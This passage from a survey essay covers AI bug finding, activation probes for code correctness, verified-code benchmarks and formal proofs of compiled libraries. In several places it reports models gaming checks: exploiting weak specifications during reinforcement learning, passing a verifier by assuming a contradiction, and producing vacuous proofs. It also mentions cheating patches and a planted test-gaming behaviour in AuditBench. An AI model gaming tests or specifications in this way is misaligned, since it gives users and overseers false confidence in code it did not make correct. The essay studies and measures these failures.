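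The researchers ran the agent on more than 100 popular Python packages and got 984 bug reports. Of the 50 they checked by hand, 56% described real bugs, and 32% described real bugs that were also worth reporting. When Claude Opus 4.1 scored all the reports, 86% of those with the highest scores were valid. The agent found that a NumPy function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution sometimes returned negative numbers, which that distribution never produces. The agent's proposed fix was wrong, and the researchers wrote the one that NumPy's maintainers accepted.

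Guessing the rule can also produce a false alarm. The agent reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday, but the maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports a different calendar. A property can also be right but too weak. To illustrate the method, Maaz and colleagues test a sorting function by checking that no element of the result exceeds the next one. A function that returns an empty list for every input passes this test. As with the two clauses for the largest number in a list, the test needs a second condition, that the result contains the same elements as the input.

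Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using a language model to find logic bugs. An oracle is anything that can tell whether a program's output is wrong. Pogorelec (2026) describes the experiment in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*. The researchers collected 21 bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite, a widely used database, and in three programs for compressing data or reading images. Claude Mythos 5 received the code from before each fix and could submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. A bug counted as found if one of these inputs made the old and fixed versions return different results. The researchers ran each method three times per bug. In half of the experiment the model saw only the code, and in the other half it also received the invariant that the bug violates.

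| Method | What happens | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found with the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads the code and tests its suspicions | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Informal correctness proofs | The model argues in words that the code keeps its rules, and looks for steps that fail | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | A tool treats the inputs as unknowns and solves for values that lead to a violation | 0 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
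| Fuzzing | A tool runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs, with checks that the model wrote | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |

The figure of 13 overstates what symbolic execution achieved, because the model found those bugs while reading the source code, and the symbolic tool confirmed only two of them. Supplying the invariant helped every method and more than doubled the number of bugs found by informal proofs. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in working out what the program should do. Once the model knows this, trying to prove the code correct is an excellent way to find bugs.

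The scoring is strict in that it counts a bug only if the model supplies an input that triggers it. But it doesn't penalize inputs that fail to trigger one, so the experiment doesn't measure false alarms, which Maaz and colleagues did a lot of manual work to remove.

In code review without the invariants, newer models found many more of the 21 bugs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five, and Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory may explain part of this improvement, as Antipov (2026) notes in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* that the newer models remember some of the old bugs. He also reports that the models found 316 other bugs in old versions of the programs, and that 189 of these were already known or fixed. The remaining 127 are better evidence that the models can find bugs they have not read about.

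The researchers also searched current software, and Claude found a flaw in macOS that let any local user change who owns system files and gain full control of the computer. Hardware that protects memory can't prevent this, because the program does something it shouldn't without corrupting memory.

A checker can itself contain logic bugs that survive for years. In Linux, informal proofs revealed more than 100 errors in the eBPF verifier, which checks small programs before they run inside the kernel. In one error, dating from 2020, the verifier correctly assumed that a certain pointer was never zero, but applied this rule to a comparison of only 32 bits. A 64-bit number such as 2<sup>32</sup> is not zero, although its lower 32 bits are. The verifier therefore accepted programs that could read memory dangerously, and a local user could exploit this to gain more privileges.

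### Signs of correctness in the activations

Running a program or having a second model review it takes extra work. A model already computes activations while it writes the program, and a probe can read them with very little extra computation. If the activations contain information about whether the program is correct, a user could get a warning without writing any tests.

*Correctness Assessment of Code Generated by Large Language Models Using Internal Representations* (2025) presents such a probe, OPENIA. In one experiment, the researchers train it on a model's activations during tasks from the MBPP benchmark and test it on the same model's activations during tasks from another benchmark, HumanEval. This checks whether the probe can do more than recognize problems from its training data. But both benchmarks consist of short, self-contained Python functions, so even a perfect result would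 be weak evidence that the probe works for other languages or for changes to a large project. OPENIA can also use the activations for the first few tokens, which could allow a tool to intervene before the model finishes a faulty program.

Developers of such a probe must choose which layers and tokens to read. The OPENIA researchers compare several options, and *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) proposes a method that chooses the layers and tokens dynamically.

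Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, look for the signal by comparing correct and incorrect programs for the same task. The simplest way to use such pairs is to average the differences between their activations. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are the activations for the correct and incorrect programs in pair *i*, the average is

$$v = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(h_i^+ - h_i^-\right)$$

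A new program with activation *h* then gets the score $v \cdot h$. Both programs in a pair attempt the same task, so subtracting one activation from the other removes much of the information about the task.

In four models, the signal that Ribeiro and Devanbu extracted did better than both the model's stated confidence and the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the log probabilities that the model gave to each token in the program. Log-likelihood measures how typical the text is, so it can miss common mistakes. For example, a loop that stops one step too early may be nearly as probable as the correct one.

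They also used the signal to choose the best of several programs without running any tests. This is easier than deciding whether a program is safe to use, because a ranking always puts some program first, even if all of them are wrong. Neither of the two alternatives involves rereading the finished program, so a more demanding comparison would be with code review by a strong model, which can also supply an input that demonstrates the fault.

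*Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that directions found with a sparse autoencoder detect incorrect code with an F1 score of 0.821. F1 combines precision *P*, the share of alarms that are right, with recall *R*, the share of faulty programs that the detector catches:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

How good this score is depends heavily on how many of the programs were faulty. If 70% were, a useless detector that flags every program would have a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.82. If only 10% were, the same detector would score 0.18, and 0.821 would be a very good result. The directions still worked after developers further trained the base model to follow instructions, so a detector may not need replacing every time a model changes.

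The study also found that successful code generation depended on the model attending more to the test cases in the prompt than to the problem description. The internal signal may therefore partly reflect whether a program fits those test cases, which a user could check by running them.

### Detecting an error and correcting it

Steering a model means adding a direction to its activations while it writes. If the direction represents correctness, this might produce better code. In the sparse autoencoder study, steering fixed 4.04% of programs and corrupted 14.66%. If the first figure is a share of the originally wrong programs and the second a share of the originally right ones, constant steering fixes more programs than it corrupts only when more than 78% are wrong to begin with.

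*Interpretability without actionability* (2026), a study outside programming, states in its title that mechanistic methods cannot correct a model's errors "despite near-perfect internal representations". In one experiment, the researchers set features associated with hazards to their average activation in cases where the model had correctly recognized a hazard, or to twice that level. The model's output may not depend on the information that a probe finds.

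An internal signal that the model is gaming its tests would be especially valuable, since the visible tests can't reveal it. A sparse autoencoder gave a hint of such gaming in the AuditBench model that writes code to fit the tests, but researchers had planted that behavior. The database agent might be harder to catch because nobody had told it that the store must keep arbitrary values, so it may have taken the shortcut without representing it as a trick.

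### What a good detector would let through

Suppose a detector catches 90% of faulty programs and raises a false alarm for 10% of correct ones. These are assumed numbers, not measurements. If a model writes 1,000 programs and 10% of them are faulty, the result is:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty programs | 90 | 10 |
| 900 correct programs | 90 | 810 |

Of the 820 programs that pass, 10 are faulty, or about 1.2%, compared with 10% of all 1,000 programs. But half of the 180 alarms are false, so developers may well start to ignore the warnings.

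On hard tasks the same detector is much less useful. If 900 of the 1,000 programs are faulty, it passes 90 of them along with 90 of the 100 correct ones, so half of the programs that pass are faulty. This calculation assumes the detector works as well on hard tasks as on easy ones, which a test on short functions can't establish.

The sparse autoencoder study suggests using a detector to decide when to steer, so that most correct programs are not steered. With the assumed detector, 10% faulty programs and the steering rates read as above, steering the 180 flagged programs would repair about four faulty ones and break about 13 correct ones. At least 78% of the flagged programs would have to be faulty for steering to repair more programs than it breaks. Sending the flagged programs to a reviewer is a better use of the detector.

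### One score for every input

Take a version of the program for finding the largest number in a list that starts from 0 instead of the first element:

```
def largest(a):
    best = 0
    for x in a:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Suppose a model writes a program to find the largest number in a list. The program is right for every list that contains a positive number, but for the list −3, −5 it returns 0, which isn't in the list. Suppose also that a detector read the model's activations while the model was writing the program and gave the program a 97% chance of being correct. The activations were fixed before anyone chose an input, so the score is the same for 3, 7, 2 as for −3, −5. At best, the score means that 97% of programs with similar activations were correct. It doesn't rule out a failure on any particular input of this program.

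A proof must cover every input. The loop invariant for the original program requires `best` to be one of the elements examined so far. Here the program sets `best` to 0 before examining any elements, so the attempted proof fails at its first step and points to the faulty line.

Reading the activations more accurately would not turn the score into a proof that the program is correct. Even if a tool could prove that the model represents its program as correct, that representation could be wrong.

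The detector also depends on the labels in its training data. In MBPP and HumanEval, a program counts as correct if it passes the benchmark's tests. If those tests contain only lists with positive numbers, the version that starts from 0 counts as correct, and the detector learns to classify similar programs as correct. This limits what a user gains by combining the two methods. If tests and a detector each miss 10% of faulty programs and their misses are independent, only 1% will escape both. But a detector trained on test results will tend to miss the same programs as the tests, so the share that escapes both will probably be higher.

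## Benchmarks in which models write code together with a proof

A language model can write a proof along with a program, and a verifier can then check that the program meets its specification for every valid input. Researchers have measured how often models succeed at this in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Scores have risen quickly, but a high score means little if the specifications are weak, because a verifier accepts a correct proof even when the specification guarantees almost nothing.

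### The largest number in Dafny

In Dafny, `requires` introduces a precondition and `ensures` a postcondition. The program that finds the largest number in a list looks like this, with `|a|` for the length of the list:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures best in a
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[j] <= best
{
  best := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
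    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant best in a
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> a[j] <= best
  {
    if a[i] > best { best := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The lines that begin with `invariant` have no effect when the program runs, but the proof needs them. Dafny doesn't simulate the loop, so after the loop ends, it can use only the invariants to reason about the variables that the loop changes. Without them, it could not rule out that `best` is −50 and would reject this correct program.

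Dafny turns the program into a series of formulas for the SMT solver, which checks that:

- the invariants hold before the first pass through the loop;
- each pass keeps them true;
- they imply the postcondition when the loop ends, at which point `i` equals the length of the list;
- the loop does end, because `|a| - i` shrinks with every pass and never falls below zero;
- the program never reads a position outside the list.

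To check that a pass keeps the last invariant true, the solver searches for a pass that breaks it. Let *b* be the old value of `best` and *b′* the new one. If the program has just found a larger element, a violation would need numbers with

$$\forall j<i:\ a_j \le b, \qquad a_i > b, \qquad b' = a_i, \qquad \exists j \le i:\ a_j > b'$$

No such numbers exist, because the elements before position *i* are at most *b*, which is less than *b′*, and the element at position *i* equals *b′*. The solver finds this contradiction without the programmer having to write it down. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) explains that if a check fails, Dafny reports the line and can sometimes give a counterexample. A model can use these messages to revise its program or its invariants.

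### Verus and Lean

Verus applies the same method to programs in the mainstream language Rust. Rust's integers have a fixed size, so the proof must also show that every result fits. For example, a program that searches a sorted list by repeatedly halving an interval must compute the midpoint between the interval's ends, `lo` and `hi`. The obvious formula, `(lo + hi) / 2`, can fail because the sum may be too large for the integer type. A reference solution in *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses `lo + (hi - lo) / 2`. Both formulas work in Dafny, because its ordinary integers have no upper limit.

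In Lean, the program is usually a mathematical function and the specification is a theorem about it. For example, a recursive function can find the largest number in a list. For a list with one element, it returns that element. For a longer list, it returns the larger of the first element *x* and the largest number *m* in the rest. The proof is by induction on the length of the list. If the function is correct for the rest of the list, its result for the whole list is either *x* or *m*, so the result occurs in the list. The result is also at least as large as both, so no element exceeds it.

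Whoever writes a Lean proof chooses these steps with commands called tactics, which can, for example, start an induction or split a claim into cases. Some tactics handle routine steps automatically, but the writer must find the overall argument. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes the trade-off between the two kinds of tool, in which more automation makes proofs faster to write but limits what they can express.

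All three languages let users leave gaps in a proof, with `assume` in Dafny and Verus and `sorry` in Lean. Benchmarks therefore have to reject answers that use these commands to skip the proof.

### Scores for code, specifications and proofs

VeriContest consists of 1,006 problems from the programming competition sites LeetCode and Codeforces, with solutions in Rust and proofs in Verus. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues tested ten models on each part of the work separately and then on all parts together. The models received a correct program and specification for the proof task, but only an English description for the other tasks in the table. Each model had one attempt.

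| Model | Code | Specification | Proof | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.51% | 57.16% | 13.82% | 6.76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.43% | 27.24% | 12.52% | 3.58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.14% | 22.56% | 12.92% | 3.68% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.50% | 0.40% | 4.57% | 0.20% |

The models could solve nearly all the problems but seldom prove a solution correct, even one they were given. Multiplying GPT-5.5's three separate scores gives 7.7%, so its low combined score is roughly what we would expect if success at each step were independent.

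Part of the difficulty is unfamiliar notation. When GPT-5.5 had to write code from the formal specification instead of the English description, its score fell from 97.51% to 77.44%. A common error was using Verus's unlimited mathematical integers in the executable part of the program, where Verus doesn't allow them.

Single-attempt results also understate what models can do with a verifier's error messages. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 14.5% after one round of repair and 48.5% after ten. With ten independent attempts and no error messages, it proved only 20.5%.

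Other benchmarks compare the three languages. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) collects 12,504 formal specifications, and a model has to write both a program and a proof for each. The tasks differ from language to language, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the language. Zhao and colleagues addressed this with equivalent specifications of 77 classical algorithms in all three languages.

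| Benchmark and date | Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vericoding, September 2025 | Best single model in each language | 67.5% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Vericoding, September 2025 | At least one of nine models | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |
| ALGOVERI, February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash, 15 rounds of repair | 40.3% | 24.7% | 7.8% |
| ALGOVERI, February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 rounds of repair | 42.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |

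Models do much better in Dafny than in Verus or Lean, even when the specifications are equivalent. Zhao and colleagues found that models could usually write valid Dafny code and concentrate on its logic. In Verus they often got stuck on syntax, and in Lean they struggled to find the right proof steps and sometimes made up tactics or lemmas.

### How fast the scores have risen

DafnyBench has the longest record of results. It consists of 782 verified programs from which the invariants and other hints have been removed, and the model has to restore enough of them for Dafny to accept the program again. Bursuc and colleagues report that the best result rose from 68% in June 2024, with Claude 3 Opus, to 89% in September 2025, with Claude Opus 4.1. (Their abstract gives 96%, which counts every program that at least one of several models completed.) In June 2026, Breen and colleagues reached 92.7%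 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in a system that allows up to 20 rounds of repair. The same model scored 68.5% in a single attempt, so scores are hard to compare unless the number of attempts is the same.

Results on Lean proofs have improved even faster. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that divides a proof into goals and allocates computation among them. In October 2026, with GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested, the system solved up to 100% of the tasks on two Lean benchmarks. Yao and colleagues also used Verina and CLEVER, which form part of the vericoding benchmark. In September 2025, nine models together had solved only 25.4% of the Verina tasks and 8.1% of the CLEVER tasks in Lean. Those models had to write the programs too, whereas Yao and colleagues supplied the program and the specification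 and asked only for the proof.

The system also solved 60.5% of the proof tasks in Vero, a benchmark based on whole code repositories. *Vero* (2026) counts a task as solved only if the model proves every specification in it. When the model also writes the code, a missing proof may mean that the code violates the specification.

### When the model writes the specification

Better provers do not help a user whose specification is wrong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests only whether models can write specifications, using 581 problems from Codeforces. In May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% right, GPT-5.3 Codex 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1%, while three open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. The models could run Verus and revise their answers, which may be one reason these scores are higher than most on VeriContest.

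One of their examples shows how a specification can go wrong. The task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number isn't there. A precondition that requires each element to be larger than the one before is too strict, because it excludes lists with repeated numbers. A postcondition that accepts any position of the number is too weak, because it doesn't require the first one. A postcondition that always requires a position of the number, and doesn't allow −1, is too strong, because no program can satisfy it when the number is missing.

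Such mistakes don't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the problem. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3 Codex had written a wrong specification and found that it had solved 153 of them correctly in Python.

*Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (Qian, Dong and colleagues, September 2026) tested four models on 400 problems in C, Java, Rust and Python. The models had to write a specification and then a program that satisfied it. On average, 71% of the programs passed the verifier, but only about 44% passed and also had a specification that covered the whole requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 did best, with about 60%, or 65.5% with a system that helps it formulate requirements and repair code. In *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro obtained proofs for 75.6% of 164 tasks, but only 77 tasks (47%) met all the criteria for success.

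A more complete specification can lower the number of programs that pass verification. When Qian and colleagues had Kimi K2.7 Code list the requirements before formalizing them, its Rust specifications covered an average of 76% of the required conditions, up from 70%. But the number of verified programs fell from 91 to 60 out of 100, probably because the new specifications were harder to satisfy. Ranking models by how often the verifier accepts their work therefore rewards weak specifications.

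Tan trained models on specifications derived from a set of programming exercises, rewarding every program that Dafny accepted. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but he found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. After he removed the weak specifications and let the models respond to error messages, the success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%.

### Proofs of almost nothing

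Suppose a model answers the request for the largest number with this:

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (best: int)
  requires |a| > 0
{
  best := 0;
}
```

Dafny accepts the program. There is no postcondition to prove, so Dafny only checks that the program stops and never reads outside the list, which is obvious here. Adding `ensures best >= 0` doesn't change the result, because 0 satisfies that condition. Dafny still verifies the program, even though it returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

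The postcondition is also too weak if it omits the requirement that the result occur in the list. A program can then satisfy it by adding up the absolute values of all the elements and returning 15.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) measured how common such proofs are. In one experiment, they used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system that has a model write Dafny code and then translates it into Python. They ran the system ten times on each problem in three benchmarks. They checked whether each program that Dafny accepted had a postcondition, and whether any postcondition mentioned a predicate or function defined in the separate specification file.

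| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny accepts the program | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Share of those with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Share of those with a postcondition tied to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the example in the system's prompt. It has no postcondition and lists the expected results as `expect` statements, which Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Vempaty and colleagues followed the original prompt exactly. They criticize the use of the acceptance rate as a measure of success, not the system itself.

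Most of the programs were probably correct, but almost all the evidence for this comes from testing rather than from the proofs. On HumanEval, 92.6% of all samples passed the standard tests, and 77.4% passed a stricter set.

Vempaty and colleagues caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to the separate specification. The Dafny program at the beginning of this section would fail their check because it writes out both conditions instead of naming a predicate. A postcondition would also pass the check if it named a predicate that is true for every input. The 1.9% is therefore not the share of programs with a meaningful specification. I find the middle row more informative because it shows that about 90% to 95% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, and so no proof that their results are correct.

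Their own system, VCG, accepts a program only if each component has a postcondition tied to the specification. They used it to produce Rust programs and then ran hidden tests on those whose components had all been verified. On MBPP-Rust, a set of short exercises, 124 of 1,080 programs (11.48%) failed. On the LeetCode problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

These failures may be due to weak specifications, errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust, incorrect tests, or correct programs exceeding a resource limit. The totals don't show how many failures each caused.

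Passing the tests doesn't show that the specification is right either. Vempaty and colleagues applied VeriContest's own criteria, which include separate checks of the precondition and the postcondition, to the 1,316 LeetCode programs that were verified and passed the tests. Only 535 (40.7%) met all the criteria.

### Testing a specification with wrong answers

A postcondition should reject wrong results, so researchers can test it with wrong results. Xie and colleagues wrote Post2Exe, a tool that translates a postcondition into an ordinary program that accepts or rejects a given result. If a function should return the largest number in a list, its postcondition should accept only 7 for the list 5, 3, 7. The postcondition `best >= 0` also accepts 0, so a single test shows that it is too weak.

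To get plausible wrong results, researchers introduce errors into a correct program and run it. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) describes swapping plus and minus or "and" and "or", then asking a language model for subtler faults if these don't suffice. VeriContest has a median of 2,610 wrong results per problem. These results revealed 60 incomplete postconditions in the benchmark's own specifications. One postcondition, for a program that returns the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, accepted the positions −9 and −8. The tool could translate only 85% of the postconditions, so people had to review the rest, such as those that refer to infinitely many values.

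This method misses any error that the chosen wrong results don't reveal. For example, if we reverse the comparison in the program for the largest number, it returns the smallest. A postcondition that only requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects all the wrong results this program produces, so the test doesn't show that the postcondition should also require the result to be in the list. A result of 15 for the list 5, 3, 7 would have shown this, because the postcondition accepts it.

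Agarwal and colleagues tested specifications with inputs that Codeforces competitors had devised to break each other's programs. The success rate of GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 77% to 58% when they added tests with invalid inputs and wrong results to the tests with valid ones. When GPT-5.3 Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that the tests had shown to be wrong.

### Mutants and reference specifications

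Another approach is to keep the specification fixed, alter the program, and check whether the verifier still accepts it. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which covers fixes to real software, reports that its specifications rejected about 99% of 25,457 altered programs. The paper treats this as a measure of how tight the specifications are, not whether they are correct. For example, a precise specification of the smallest number would reject nearly every alteration of a program that finds it, but would be useless to someone who wants the largest. A specification that accepts an altered program isn't always weak, either. Changing `>` to `>=` in the Dafny program doesn't affect its results, so even a perfect specification has to accept the change.

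A comparison with a trusted reference specification can cover all inputs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, let Verus try to prove that the two are equivalent. For a generated postcondition *Q* and a reference *Q*<sub>0</sub>, this requires

$$Q \Rightarrow Q_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q_0 \Rightarrow Q$$

If *Q* omits the condition that the result must occur in the list, it accepts 15 for the list 5, 3, 7 while *Q*<sub>0</sub> does not, so the first implication is false. If *Q* is stricter than *Q*<sub>0</sub>, the second implication is false. The method compares preconditions in the same way.

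In October 2026, Wang and colleagues checked the specifications in 13,716 files that models had generated for 762 tasks. In the three main checks, they looked for trivially true specifications, tested each specification on right and wrong results, and compared it with a reference. Only 42.3% of the files that Verus accepted passed all three without a warning. The tests alone rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. Among the files that passed the tests, Verus could prove the specification equivalent to the reference in only 63.2%. The remaining files are not necessarily wrong, because Verus may fail to prove that two specifications are equivalent even when they are.

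The reference can also contain errors. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 references that had looked suspicious and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one, 10 of the 11 generated specifications that had failed the comparison were equivalent to the repaired version. ALGOVERI relies mainly on experts to write and review its specifications, partly because an earlier audit had found errors in 10% of Verina's specifications, which had been validated with tests.

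Having one model write the specification and another the program might expose misunderstandings, but only if the second model works independently. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026) describes an audit to detect programs that satisfy the postcondition by calling the specification's own predicate. Similarly, if a specification file contains a function that computes the largest number, the program can call it. Any mistake in that function then affects both the program and the specification, and the proof still succeeds.

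### Correct but too slow

None of these checks will find a requirement that is missing from the description, the tests and the reference. Breen and colleagues ran into this problem with 250 competition problems they translated into Dafny. Their system verified 56.4% of its solutions, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. They then translated the 127 verified solutions to the easy and medium problems into Python and ran the original competition tests. Only 38 passed. The other 89 exceeded the time or memory limit, and none gave a wrong answer.

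The specifications required correct results but set no limit on time or memory, so the system could use slow methods that are easier to prove correct. The translation into Python also slowed the programs down. Zhao and colleagues saw the same tendency toward simpler methods in ALGOVERI, where a language model checks whether each verified program uses the requested algorithm. In Dafny, 55.8% of Gemini 3 Flash's solutions passed the verifier, but only 40.3% also passed this check. Some of the rejected solutions had passed the verifier by assuming a contradiction, from which anything follows. Others were correct but left out the step that makes the requested algorithm fast.

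## Machine-checked proofs of software in use

Most benchmark programs are short, and nobody depends on them. In late 2026, several groups used AI agents to prove properties of software that people already run, mostly in its compiled form. The broadest of these projects is a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification start-up. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries.

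### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

The proofs start from fuzz tests that the libraries' developers already maintain for OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test takes arbitrary bytes, passes them to the library and crashes if something goes wrong. For a compression library, it might look like this:

```
def fuzz_test(data):
    packed = compress(data)
    assert decompress(packed) == data
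```

A fuzzer runs such a test on a sample of inputs, but Claude had to prove that the test does not fail on any input smaller than 64 MB, of which there are more than 10<sup>150,000,000</sup>.

*Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A compiler turns the library and the fuzz test into one executable file and adds checks called sanitizers, which stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or does something the C language leaves undefined. A program that reads one byte past the end of an array would often carry on with a wrong value, but the sanitizers make it crash, so a proof that the program never crashes rules out these errors too. If the fuzz test contains an assertion like the one above, the proof also shows that decompression always recovers the original data.

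A tool then combines the executable with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the entire statement to prove. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's core checks it.

If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool then generates a new statement for the patched executable, which Claude proves. Claude could cheat with a patch that makes the program exit immediately, since such a program never crashes. The pipeline therefore penalizes patches and gives extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects. It also logs every patch for an audit.

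### What "never crashes" means for machine code

A proof about a library's executable covers everything that runs, including the standard C library. A proof about the C code would not catch mistakes that the compiler introduces. It would also need a formal description of C, which is harder to describe than individual machine instructions.

Anthropic and Theorem chose machine code for RISC-V processors, although far more computers use x86. Malte Leip of the security company Zellic writes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) that they did so because the x86 instruction set is substantially more complex. In his example, a routine that compares two pieces of text takes 14 RISC-V instructions in musl, the small C library that Anthropic and Theorem used. The version that the more common library glibc selected on his x86 processor has 316 instructions,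 including 45 jumps.

The statement also needs a definition of a crash. *SafeJIT* (2026), about a verified compiler that generates machine code while a program runs, gives one. It models the state of a process as its registers, its memory with permissions for each page, and a simplified record of open files. Each step executes one instruction or one system call. The rules provide no next step wherever a real process would crash, for instance when it writes to read-only memory, so a crash is a state in which the process is stuck.

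One can prove that a process never gets stuck by finding a set *I* of states with three properties:

$$\sigma_0 \in I$$

$$\sigma \in I \ \wedge\ \sigma \to \sigma' \ \Rightarrow\ \sigma' \in I$$

$$\sigma \in I \ \Rightarrow\ \sigma \text{ is a normal exit, or } \sigma \to \sigma' \text{ for some } \sigma'$$

The initial state $\sigma_0$ is in the set, no step leads out of it, and no state in it is stuck. The set plays the same role as the loop invariant in the program that finds the largest number, but it has to describe the registers and memory at every point in the program being verified. A program that loops forever doesn't get stuck, but Anthropic and Theorem's statement requires the program to end, so the proof must also rule out infinite loops.

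All this makes the proofs very long. A typical one has about 600,000 lines, according to Lim and colleagues. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives about 18,000 instructions for a program of this kind, so the proof averages about 33 lines per instruction.

### What the 239 proofs cover

Claude completed proofs for 239 fuzz tests, about two per library, and found hundreds of bugs in the process. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, so fuzzers were unlikely ever to find them. One vulnerability was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

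A repair to the library's C code can help users on any processor, but the theorems hold only for single-threaded, statically linked RISC-V programs. Leip quotes the researchers as saying that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM and link them to glibc at run time. A compiler produces different instructions for those machines, and nobody has proved anything about those instructions.

Lim and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which would apply on any processor. A fuzz test usually makes one fixed sequence of calls to the library, so the proof covers only that sequence and not the other ways programs use the library. They illustrate this with a small invented library that opens a stream of data, reads from it and closes it. The read function should never return more data than is left in the stream, but it checks the requested amount against the stream's total size instead.

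Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program makes two reads of 40 bytes each. On the second read only 24 bytes are left, but the function compares 40 with the total of 64, so it copies 40 bytes and reads 16 bytes past the end. The fuzz test opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read the whole stream is still left, so the faulty comparison gives the right answer, and the theorem is true for every input up to 64 MB.

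They propose fuzz tests that interpret their input as a list of calls and carry out any list that the library's rules allow. A proof about such a test would cover every program that uses the library correctly, but it would be harder to find because it has to deal with arbitrarily long sequences of calls and data that persists between them. They have published such tests for 29 libraries as a challenge to developers of AI provers.

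Their criticism doesn't mean that the 239 proofs are trivial. A library for reading a file format typically does most of its processing in one or two calls, and an attacker who controls only the file can't change which calls the program makes. In other cases, Anthropic's proofs covered more than crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib, a compression format, conforms to the published standard.

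### Planted bugs in a generated interpreter

Anthropic and Theorem studied how well proof catches mistakes in code that a model has written, which the work on existing libraries doesn't show. Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and checked it with Verus. The researchers planted bugs in it and compared random testing with proof.

An invented bug illustrates the difference between the two methods. Unlike Rust's ordinary integers, Python's have no upper limit. An interpreter that adds two numbers with Rust's 64-bit arithmetic and ignores overflow would compute

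$$9{,}223{,}372{,}036{,}854{,}775{,}807 + 1 = -9{,}223{,}372{,}036{,}854{,}775{,}808$$

A random tester that adds two numbers below a million never triggers this overflow. If it draws both numbers from the full 64-bit range, one addition in four overflows, and it finds the bug almost at once. Whether random testing finds a bug therefore depends on how the tester chooses inputs. If a bug affects only one 64-bit number, a tester drawing from the full range at a billion tests per second would take almost 600 years on average to hit that number. A proof doesn't depend on the choice of inputs, and Verus would reject the addition because the sum doesn't always fit.

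Unlike proof, random testing doesn't need a specification. A tester can run the same program in the new interpreter and in ordinary Python and compare the results. To prove the interpreter correct, somebody first has to write down what Python does, and Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython* that no precise definition exists. In practice, the behavior of the standard interpreter, CPython, defines the language.

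In one project, Claude Opus 5.5 copied CPython's functions into Lean one at a time. The agent tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, and the accepted work covered about 16% of CPython. The project produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. However, unlike a proof about an executable, the theorems are about the Lean copies, and only the tests connect these to the C code that people run.

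### Signal's compiled code

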